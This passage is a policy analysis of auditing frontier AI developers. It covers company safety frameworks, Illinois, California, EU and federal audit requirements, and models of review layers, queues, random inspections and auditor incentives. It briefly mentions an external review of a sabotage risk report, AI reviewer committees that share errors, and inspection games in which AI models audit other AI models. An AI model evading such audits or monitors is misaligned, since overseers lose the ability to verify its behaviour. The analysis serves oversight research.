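OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. OpenAI (2026) describes one of them, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the process that Stelling and colleagues describe, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The leaders can decide without the group, but a board committee can review their decision and the board can reverse it.

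OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. This is close to a safety case, a kind of document that began in safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). An auditor could use the list of foreseeable changes to check quickly whether the argument still holds. OpenAI also commits to assessing the framework yearly and to continuing legal and compliance reviews, which are usually second-line work. Like Anthropic, OpenAI names no internal audit function.

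Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives outsiders less information, at least in the version that Stelling and colleagues examined. The company sets "Critical Capability Levels" for dangerous abilities and may update its safety cases after a release if monitoring suggests it should. However, the framework identifies the reviewers of changes to it only as "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies only advise or also have oversight powers.

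### Scores for internal audit

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention it, 25% if it partly addresses it, 50% if it covers it moderately well, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others reviewed them. The table shows the results for the five companies that scored above zero on internal audit, plus OpenAI.

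| Company | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | External audit | All governance criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 90% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 50% | 35% |

Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA also scored 0% on internal audit. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which is a reason to treat G42's scores with some caution.

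The scores measure what companies promise in these frameworks, not what they do. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit because its framework falls under the company's general governance procedures, which include internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would assess AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA scored 0% because they don't promise to use internal auditors on AI risk, but they probably have them, since Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies.

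Since then, Anthropic has rewritten the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, and OpenAI has added the Frontier Governance Framework. Neither change created a named internal audit function, so both companies would probably still score low. Since April 2026, Anthropic has strengthened outside checks by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers.

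Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) also changed what an auditor would have to judge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy set out which safeguards each level of capability required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. Auditing an argument takes longer than checking whether each safeguard on a list is in place, and competent auditors may disagree about the result. But a company can have every safeguard on an outdated list and still be unsafe, so auditing the argument may tell us more about the risk.

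### Do good records shorten an external audit or steer it?

Good records probably save time. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to take longer when information is scattered, and a capability report gathers much of it in one place. Auditors can also learn from records about flaws they would otherwise have to discover by running tests. For example, Anthropic disclosed in an internal Capability Report that its evaluations had left out basic techniques, so readers would have known that the model might be more capable than its scores suggested. However, nobody seems to have timed external audits with and without such records.

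Records can also limit what auditors find. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions rather than direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. METR marked where the support was strong or limited, but a list of assumptions does little to reveal a problem that nobody thought to include. A full safety case can also miss a fatal hazard, as the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft did.

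Anthropic's rules for external review of its Risk Reports involve the same trade-off. Reviewers get an almost unredacted report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its evidence and reasoning. The short deadline is realistic because Anthropic's staff have already assembled the material. The company expects to answer follow-up questions, but it doesn't promise reviewers the test logs or the internal feedback that goes to the board. Reviewers should be able to find a weak argument, but they might never learn of a worrying test result that the report omitted.

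Auditors can use the company's records to save time, then spend some of that time on evidence the company didn't select. They could ask to see the internal feedback and talk to staff who disagreed with a release, although staff may write more cautiously if they expect outsiders to read their comments. They could also take their list of releases from the deployment logs instead of the risk team's files. If the logs show 14 releases and the files contain recommendations for only 12, the auditors should start with the other two.

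## What laws and agreements require

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

Illinois's audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must hire an outside auditor every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the act's section on the safety frameworks that developers must publish (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor reports whether the developer complied and makes recommendations. Only the state's attorney general can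 enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California and New York passed frontier AI laws before Illinois did, and the Illinois act closely follows their definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework and to report on new models and serious incidents. Neither requires an annual independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to involve any.

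In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. One gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Companies do not have to hire IVOs. The companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits that law covers.

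In the European Union, the main document is the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test these models. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is similar to one that the company has already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

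### The federal bill and the White House accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they comply with their own framework, according to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service. Very large developers would also need a federally licensed IVO to assess them continuously. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

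The bill was still in committee in mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a larger package of AI bills might reach the House floor in December. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

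President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its mix of internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises to have an internal team check its controls, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

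The table compares the measures. The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

| Measure | Who must be audited | By whom | How often | Documents | Who sees them | What the auditor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | An independent third party | Yearly from 2028 | Framework, transparency reports, risk summaries, incident reports, audit report | Public: framework and transparency reports. State: risk summaries and incident reports. The act also sets rules for publishing audit results | Compliance |
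| California SB 53 | Nobody | – | – | Framework, transparency reports, risk summaries, incident reports | Public: framework and transparency reports. State: the rest | – |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, but companies may choose an audit | Registered auditors from 2029; IVOs are optional | No set interval | Signed audit report; each IVO's yearly report on its methods and funding | The company gets the audit report; the state gets the IVO's yearly report | Compliance with state law |
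| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Public: framework and transparency reports. State: incident reports | – |
| EU code | Signatories' most capable models (tests, not a company audit) | Company staff and independent evaluators, with exceptions | For each model, with later updates | Framework; a report on each model | EU AI Office; the public may get summaries | The model's risks and safeguards |
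| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | An independent auditor | Yearly | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Public: framework and transparency reports. Federal overseer, and states that opt in: incident reports | Compliance |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | The same test, with thresholds of $5 billion and $10 billion | A federally licensed IVO | Continuously | As above, plus unredacted material for the IVO | As above | Adequacy |
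| White House accord | The six signatories | An "auditor or evaluator" | No set interval | None specified beyond reports to the board | An independent board committee | Whether controls work as intended |

### Following a policy and having a good one

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its policy or the law requires. A company can pass one and still fail an adequacy audit, which checks whether what it did was enough to keep the risk acceptably low.

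Suppose that, under its framework, a company will have contractors try 1,000 times to get past the model's filters and obtain help with a biological weapon, and will release the model if no more than 3% of the attempts succeed. The logs show 1,000 attempts and 30 successes, and the right executive signed the release. An auditor checking compliance with the framework would pass the company.

An auditor of adequacy would ask what a 3% success rate means when a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same, independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is:

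1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

The filter would barely slow a patient attacker, so the auditor should fail the policy unless the company has other protections, such as banning users after a few suspicious requests. Conversely, a company whose filters stopped every attack would fail a compliance audit if its contractors had made only 900 of the promised 1,000 attempts.

The Illinois audit is mainly about compliance. The auditor can check that the company's framework covers the topics the act lists and that the company follows the framework. The auditor might also use the recommendations to point out that a threshold looks weak, but choosing that threshold wouldn't necessarily break the law.

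An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have gone further, with two sets of standards, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One set was for meeting legal requirements, and the other was for systems that substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practices. The final law defines a covered audit only as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO still has to show that it can assess risks, so a company could hire one to judge whether its controls are adequate, but California doesn't require this.

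The accord's test falls between compliance and adequacy. If a company designed a filter to block 97% of attacks, an assessor would have to find out whether it does, not just confirm that staff switched it on. But the filter would still be working as intended even if 97% were far too low.

Under the EU code, outside evaluators test the model itself, so they may well find that its safeguards are weak. The company uses their results in its own argument that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, can question that argument. The regulator learns more about whether the safeguards are adequate than it would from a check on procedures, but the evaluators don't have to judge the company as a whole.

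Only the FRONTIER Act's top tier clearly requires an outside body to judge adequacy. That judgment is hard because someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), a Commerce Department official would write rules on the minimum contents of frameworks and on the licensing of IVOs. Unless those rules also explain how to judge whether a level of risk is acceptable, two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

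### Deadlines and triggers

Few of these measures set deadlines for auditors. Most deadlines apply to the developers' own reports, which safety staff may have to write while also answering auditors' questions.

The Illinois act requires a company to update its framework every year and publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, the company must also send the state a quarterly summary of its catastrophic risks, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026). A company that released three major models in a year would then need at least nine documents for Illinois: three transparency reports, four risk summaries, an updated framework and an audit report. It could reuse much of this text in California, which has similar requirements.

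Incident reports have their own deadlines. Illinois gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to Airia (2026), an AI software company. New York also allows 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code allows between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. A company operating in all four places might have to report one incident four times, and it would probably report by the earliest deadline and send corrections later. Auditors who use these reports should check whether they have the first or the corrected version.

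Companies also have some room to interpret the trigger "substantially modified." For example, a company that gives an existing model new tools might call this a minor update and publish no new report, even though the model could now do more damage. An annual auditor could check how the company made such decisions, but only after the release.

Like the yearly reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose, the Illinois audit doesn't delay a launch but may come long after it. If a company is audited each December, nobody from outside has to look at how it handled a January release until 11 months later.

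Under the EU code, a signatory should give the AI Office its report on a model by the time the model goes on the market. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and sends an interim version first. It also has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a better one is about to replace it.

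The exception for companies that can't find evaluators is riskier. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search, and a company that plans ahead can run this call while still training the model. But good evaluators are scarce and often busy, and a company in a hurry might prefer to find none available. The main protection against this is the code's requirement to search early, so regulators should ask when the search began.

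A required minimum testing time would be the most direct way to keep release schedules from reducing the quality of audits. Neither SB 813 nor the published wording of the accord includes one. A company could give its external evaluator three days with a model and still say it had kept its promise under the accord.

The starting dates could cause a different kind of delay. According to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill with New Oversight Requirements* (2026), the Illinois requirement begins on 1 January 2028 for companies already above the revenue threshold, while others get 90 days after crossing it. Most large developers will therefore need their first audit in the same year. California's criteria for IVOs are due the day the Illinois requirement begins, so Illinois's first auditors may have to plan their work without those criteria.

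### Can one audit serve several laws?

A single compliance audit could probably satisfy Illinois and be useful in California. The three state laws share a template, so a developer can write one framework that meets all of them, and the auditor can check it once. SB 813 also directs the California agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, for example by accepting audits that companies commissioned to meet substantially similar requirements. From 2029, a company that uses an unregistered auditor may be unable to use the report as a covered audit in California.

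The Illinois audit could also meet the accord's promise of an external assessment if it tested whether the company's controls worked. The accord doesn't set an interval or a method, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor either, so a company can easily satisfy it with work done for another purpose. An assessment done for the accord might not replace the Illinois audit, because it could cover only a few controls and never mention the framework.

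The EU code's tests cover a particular model and are due around the time of its release, so an annual compliance audit can't replace them. But an auditor in Illinois could use the test results as evidence that the company carried out the evaluations it promised in its framework. This could save weeks of work if the evaluators' contract allows the company to share their full report.

Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents a uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Under the Act, a large developer would need one compliance audit for the whole country. A very large developer would also need an adequacy assessment. Its Illinois audit reports would be useful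 background but couldn't settle whether the risk was acceptable.

An auditor licensed by one authority may need a separate licence from another, even where both accept the same audit. California and the federal bill both use the term "IVO", but a designation from California is not a federal licence. Virginia may add a third system. It has told a legislative commission to recommend a way of licensing AI auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. If each authority requires different qualifications, auditors will spend time on applications that they could otherwise spend on audits.

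### Flexible rules and weak audits

Legislators did not write detailed tests and thresholds into these laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues for flexibility. It says AI changes so quickly that governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check.

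Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. The company was able to lengthen its three-month testing interval after deciding it was too short, which would have been much harder if a law had set it.

The "verify" half of the approach is less developed. SB 53 gives the state disclosures to check but doesn't send an independent auditor into the company, so officials may struggle to notice what a disclosure leaves out. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

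Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues against the vague terms in the White House accord. The accord calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's example is a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Readers have good reason to doubt the firm's objectivity if it also helped design the controls, and customers may think the report covers more than it does if the scope left out major risks.

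Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements for auditors could bring her company business and keep out competitors. BABL AI, an AI audit firm with a similar interest, supported an earlier version of AB 1405, and its chief executive testified at a hearing on the bill. On the developers' side, a co-author of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The accord's wording supports Desai's main claim. Her suggestion that accreditation would help is more open to question, because accreditation can show that a firm follows good procedures without showing that it can find a dangerous flaw in a frontier model.

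The two arguments are mostly compatible. Ziosi and colleagues want flexibility in how companies manage risks, while Desai wants firmer rules about who checks them and what the report discloses. A law could leave the choice of tests to experts and still require independent auditors, enough access and time, and a public statement of what the auditors didn't examine.

SB 813 lets an independent verification organization (IVO) accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at reasonable market rates, and the amount can't depend on the result. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended that ban to 12 months after the audit.

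These rules still let the company choose its auditor, and in California it can choose to have none. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. This encourages companies to pay for an audit, but also to pick the least demanding one that a court would take seriously.

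## What theory predicts about review layers, queues and incentives

Before a new AI model reaches customers, a risk team and an executive may both have to approve it, and an outside auditor may examine it too. More reviewers should make releases safer and slower. Simple mathematical models can estimate both effects, but some of their assumptions fail at AI companies.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

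In 1986 the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organising approval. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. A hierarchy stops more bad proposals but also more good ones, so the better choice depends on whether approving a bad proposal or rejecting a good one does more harm (summarised in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, 2026).

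Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of safe releases and 30% of unsafe ones. If two reviewers judge independently and both must approve, they pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of safe releases and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of unsafe ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to any number of reviewers and required approvals. The table applies their formulas, assuming that 10% of releases are unsafe before review.

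| Arrangement | Safe releases that pass | Unsafe releases that pass | Chance of "unsafe" after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 81% | 9% | 1.2% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 72.9% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 97.2% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| Three reviewers, one approval is enough | 99.9% | 65.7% | 6.8% |

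Each extra layer in a hierarchy adds less safety than the one before. Out of 1,000 releases, a second reviewer stops 21 more unsafe ones and 81 more safe ones. A third stops about six more unsafe ones and 73 more safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, the third layer is worth having only if letting an unsafe release through is at least 12 times as bad as stopping a safe one. That is probably true of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but may not be true of a small update to a coding assistant.

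Sah and Stiglitz also show that a hierarchy should have fewer levels if reviews are expensive or most proposals are good. A developer could use this result to argue for a short approval chain, but it would first need good evidence that its teams rarely propose unsafe releases.

Reviewing a release in sequence takes less work than having everyone review it at once, but it takes longer. In a hierarchy, later reviewers never see what earlier ones rejected, so three layers in the example need about 2.6 reviews per release instead of three. If all three reviewers worked at the same time and the company still required all three approvals, the error rates would be the same. The reviewers would do about 16% more work, but reviewing a release that passes would take about a third as long.

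These calculations treat every review as a yes or no decision. At a real company, a reviewer can return a release with comments, and everyone benefits if the team fixes the problem. But the team might instead make only cosmetic changes and resubmit. If two reviewers judge each attempt afresh, an unsafe release has a 9% chance of passing on the first attempt and about a 25% chance of passing within three attempts.

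### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The 9% figure depends on the second reviewer forming an independent opinion. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, perhaps because the first is more senior or the launch is the next day. Unsafe releases then pass 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5% of the time. Safe ones pass 85.5% of the time, so the chance that a release is unsafe after two approvals is about 2.5%, compared with 1.2% if the reviews were independent. Copying therefore removes about half of the second review's effect on that risk.

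Reviewers can also make the same mistake without copying each other. If the capability report leaves out a worrying test result, the risk team and the executive may both approve the release because they relied on that report. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models organisations made up of people and AI agents, and it includes both problems. Reviewers who see earlier judgements may copy them, and in one version of the model all the AI agents make identical errors, so seven AI reviewers would be no better than one.

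Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how often AI reviewers share errors. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject items with known answers, such as programs that either worked or contained a planted fault, and collected 174,384 votes. On a scale where 0 means errors are unrelated and 1 means they coincide, repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00. Openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6.

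If two reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 each passed 30% of unsafe releases, both would pass about 17% of them by Li and Hai's formula, nearly as many as with the reviewer who copies half the time. The tasks were short and had clear answers, so the correlation could be quite different for release decisions. In the same experiment, most of the improvement over majority voting came from adjusting the number of required approvals to how serious each type of error was, and less than a fifth came from allowing for correlation.

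*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same concern to auditors. An auditor with no financial tie to a developer might still miss the same problems because it uses the same family of models and the same tools. The paper proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 separately for incentives, shared components and how well the evidence would withstand an adversary. The lowest grade would cap the overall one. A company can cheaply reduce copying by asking the second reviewer to read the raw test results and write down a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

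### Does each reviewer try less hard?

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises three reasons: one fault may defeat all the guards at once, each guard may make less effort because others are watching, and people may take more risks because they feel safer. At an AI company, the product team might test its filters less carefully because it expects the risk team to catch any problems.

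Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much Sagan's point about effort depends on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tries milder assumptions, in which each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

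| Guards | Minus 15 points per added guard | Minus 15% per added guard | Minus 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding even a third guard does harm, while under Bunn's mildest assumption, extra guards keep helping. Bunn notes that no public data show which assumption is right, and that larger teams can have other advantages, such as making it possible to require two people for any critical task. He recommends measuring the effect of adding guards in exercises with mock attackers.

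Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives the loss of effort from a model in which checking takes effort and everyone suffers the same punishment if an error gets through. Adding a checker makes each person's effort matter less, so everyone puts in less. The extra checker still helps if slacking a little saves people a lot of trouble, because they then slack only a little. If they must slack a lot to save much trouble, the team can miss more errors than before. This suggests judging reviewers on their own work, because shared blame lets them rely on each other.

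NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. But the reviewers may also have shared a blind spot, and one crash isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If having many reviewers leads each to make less effort, a company could address that by making each one accountable, but a shared blind spot calls for different evidence or different expertise.

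### Why queues grow so quickly

Each extra layer in a sequence also adds to the time a release takes, and the layer with the lowest capacity limits how many releases get through. Suppose an evaluation team can handle 20 releases a year, a risk team 12 and an executive 50. The company can't approve more than 12 a year, and hiring more evaluators would only make the risk team's backlog grow faster. A layer that can keep up passes work on at the rate it arrives, as a diagram from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) shows for two queues in series.

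Waiting times become long well before a team reaches its limit. For the simplest kind of queue, course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give this formula:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If an audit team can complete 10 audits a year and receives five requests a year, the average time from request to conclusion is 1 / (10 − 5) = 0.2 years, or 2.4 months. With eight requests a year, the average is six months, and with nine it is a year. In each case the audit itself takes 1.2 months on average, and the rest is waiting for it to start.

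If the team can complete 10 audits a year and receives five requests, it is idle half the time. If it receives nine, it is busy 90% of the time and takes five times as long to deliver a conclusion, so idle time that might look wasteful to a manager keeps delays short. With nine requests a year, expanding capacity from 10 to 12 audits would cut the mean time from a year to four months.

Rework uses up capacity too. If the team receives eight requests a year and a fifth of the audits need a second review as long as the first, it has 9.6 reviews to do a year. The mean time for each review, including the wait, then rises from six months to two and a half years.

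According to Bestavros (2003), the formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, that one server handles them in order, and that none are lost. It also assumes that the time each request takes varies randomly, with many short requests and a few very long ones. The formula describes long-run averages and works only if the server can handle requests faster than they arrive on average.

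Several of these assumptions fail for AI audits:

- Requests may bunch together, as they probably will for the first Illinois audits in 2028 and whenever competing companies launch models within days of each other. Bunching makes waits longer, though a regulator could shorten them by spreading annual audits over the year.
- Audits probably vary less in length than the formula assumes. If every audit took exactly 1.2 months and nine requests arrived a year, the mean time would be 6.6 months, not a year.
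- An audit firm may run several audits at once.
- Companies may not wait. If the law doesn't require an audit before a launch, a company can release the model without one. The queue then looks short because the impatient companies have left it.
- Auditors may work faster when the queue grows. They could do this by checking less, so the delay would stay short while the quality of the audits fell. A later section covers studies of how workload affects people who do checks.

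The exact times are therefore unreliable for planning audits of AI developers. But as long as requests arrive irregularly, the formula should still be right that an auditor with little spare capacity will often be late or have to cut corners.

### Sampling and surprise checks

Auditors can save time by checking a sample of records instead of all of them. If a share f of the records contain a flaw and the auditors choose n records at random from a large set, the chance that they see at least one flawed record is:

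1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose that in 5% of a company's release decisions over several years, nobody recorded why the company accepted the remaining risk. A sample of 20 decisions has a 64% chance of including at least one such case, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. If only 1% of decisions have the flaw, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including one, and auditors need a sample of about 300 to reach 95%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find repeated failures but can easily miss a single disastrous one, so it is better to examine every decision about the most dangerous models and sample the rest.

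Auditors also have to recognise the flaw. If it is in 5% of records and they notice it only half the time, their chance of finding it in a sample of 60 falls from 95% to 78%. They also have to choose the sample themselves. If the company picks the 60 records, the formula no longer applies, because the company can leave out every flawed one.

Random checks can also discourage violations. Suppose a company could save $200,000 each month by skipping a test that it has promised to run, but would lose $2 million if auditors found out. Skipping the test doesn't pay if the chance of discovery is above 10%. If auditors announce their visits and can see only what is happening at the time, the company can run the test only when they visit, so auditors would have to come every month. If they instead visit at random, with slightly more than a 10% chance each month, they deter the company with just over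 one visit a year on average.

Surprise checks help most with things that leave no reliable record, such as whether staff switch off a filter for internal users. If the company can't alter its logs, even an auditor who gave notice could find a skipped test months later. Surprise checks require standing access, since auditors who spent three weeks negotiating entry would alert the company.

Economists and mathematicians study inspections using models called inspection games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classic version in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits and the inspected party can count them. If a company knows that auditors come exactly once a year, a March visit means it won't be audited again until at least January. Deciding at random each month whether to audit avoids this, because a visit in March doesn't change the chance of one in April.

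*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that auditors and the company they inspect typically both act unpredictably in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If auditors always inspected, the company would always comply and the inspections would be a waste of money, but if they never inspected, the company would cheat. Suppose a visit costs the auditors $50,000, and catching a violation is worth $500,000 to them. A visit pays for itself only if the company is cheating at least 10% of the time, so in equilibrium the company cheats 10% of the time.

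Doubling the company's penalty from $2 million to $4 million doesn't change that, because the auditors respond by halving their visits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection games to AI models that solve tasks and others that audit them, calls this the "paradox of penalties". In this model, making visits cheaper or rewarding auditors more for finding violations would reduce cheating. But the paradox disappears if a law or contract fixes the inspection rate, because auditors then can't respond to higher fines by visiting less.

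The penalty also has to be large enough. If launching a month early earns a company more than the $1 million that Illinois can fine it for a first violation, the fine won't deter it even if it is sure to be caught, though the publicity might.

Auditors may also know less than these theoretical models assume. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) describes a game in which a company decides how thoroughly to remove data from an AI model and an auditor decides how intensively to inspect. The game assumes the auditor knows how the AI model behaves and how much data the company has to remove. An auditor of a frontier developer may not know which internal models exist, and has to find out before deciding what to sample.

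### When the client chooses and pays

The inspection games above take it for granted that auditors want to catch violations. An auditor whose client chooses and pays them may have reasons not to. Suppose the auditor finds a serious problem shortly before a launch. If they fail the release, the company will hire someone else next year, and they will lose $3 million in future fees. If they pass it, they keep the fees, but there is a 10% chance that the problem becomes public and they lose $20 million of other business. The expected loss from passing is $2 million, so passing pays better. The auditor gains from passing an unsafe release whenever:

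future fees from the client > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If the chance of exposure rose to 20%, the expected loss would be $4 million and honesty would be more profitable. Reputation can therefore keep auditors honest about problems that soon become visible, such as a filter that users get past within days of launch. It is much less effective for rare disasters, or for harms that nobody can trace to a particular release. It is also weaker if the report is secret, because the public can't tell whether the auditor missed the problem or the company ignored the warning. Because there are few frontier developers, one client may also provide a large share of an auditor's income.

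Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately, but Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards a client can be unconscious. An auditor who depends on a company may find its explanations a little more convincing.

Economists have studied a similar problem at credit rating agencies, which rate the risk of bonds and are often paid by the companies that issue them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models agencies that understate risk to win business and issuers that buy only the most favourable ratings. In this model, agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom and when more investors take ratings at face value. Competition between agencies can make the problem worse, because issuers can shop around for a better rating.

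Shopping is a problem even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a company asks three independent auditors for a preliminary opinion and publishes only the most favourable one. This is a polyarchy with three reviewers, so 65.7% of unsafe releases would get a pass. Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they learn the rating and that every rating be made public. Readers would then see if a pass came with two fails, and would draw a very different conclusion than from the pass alone.

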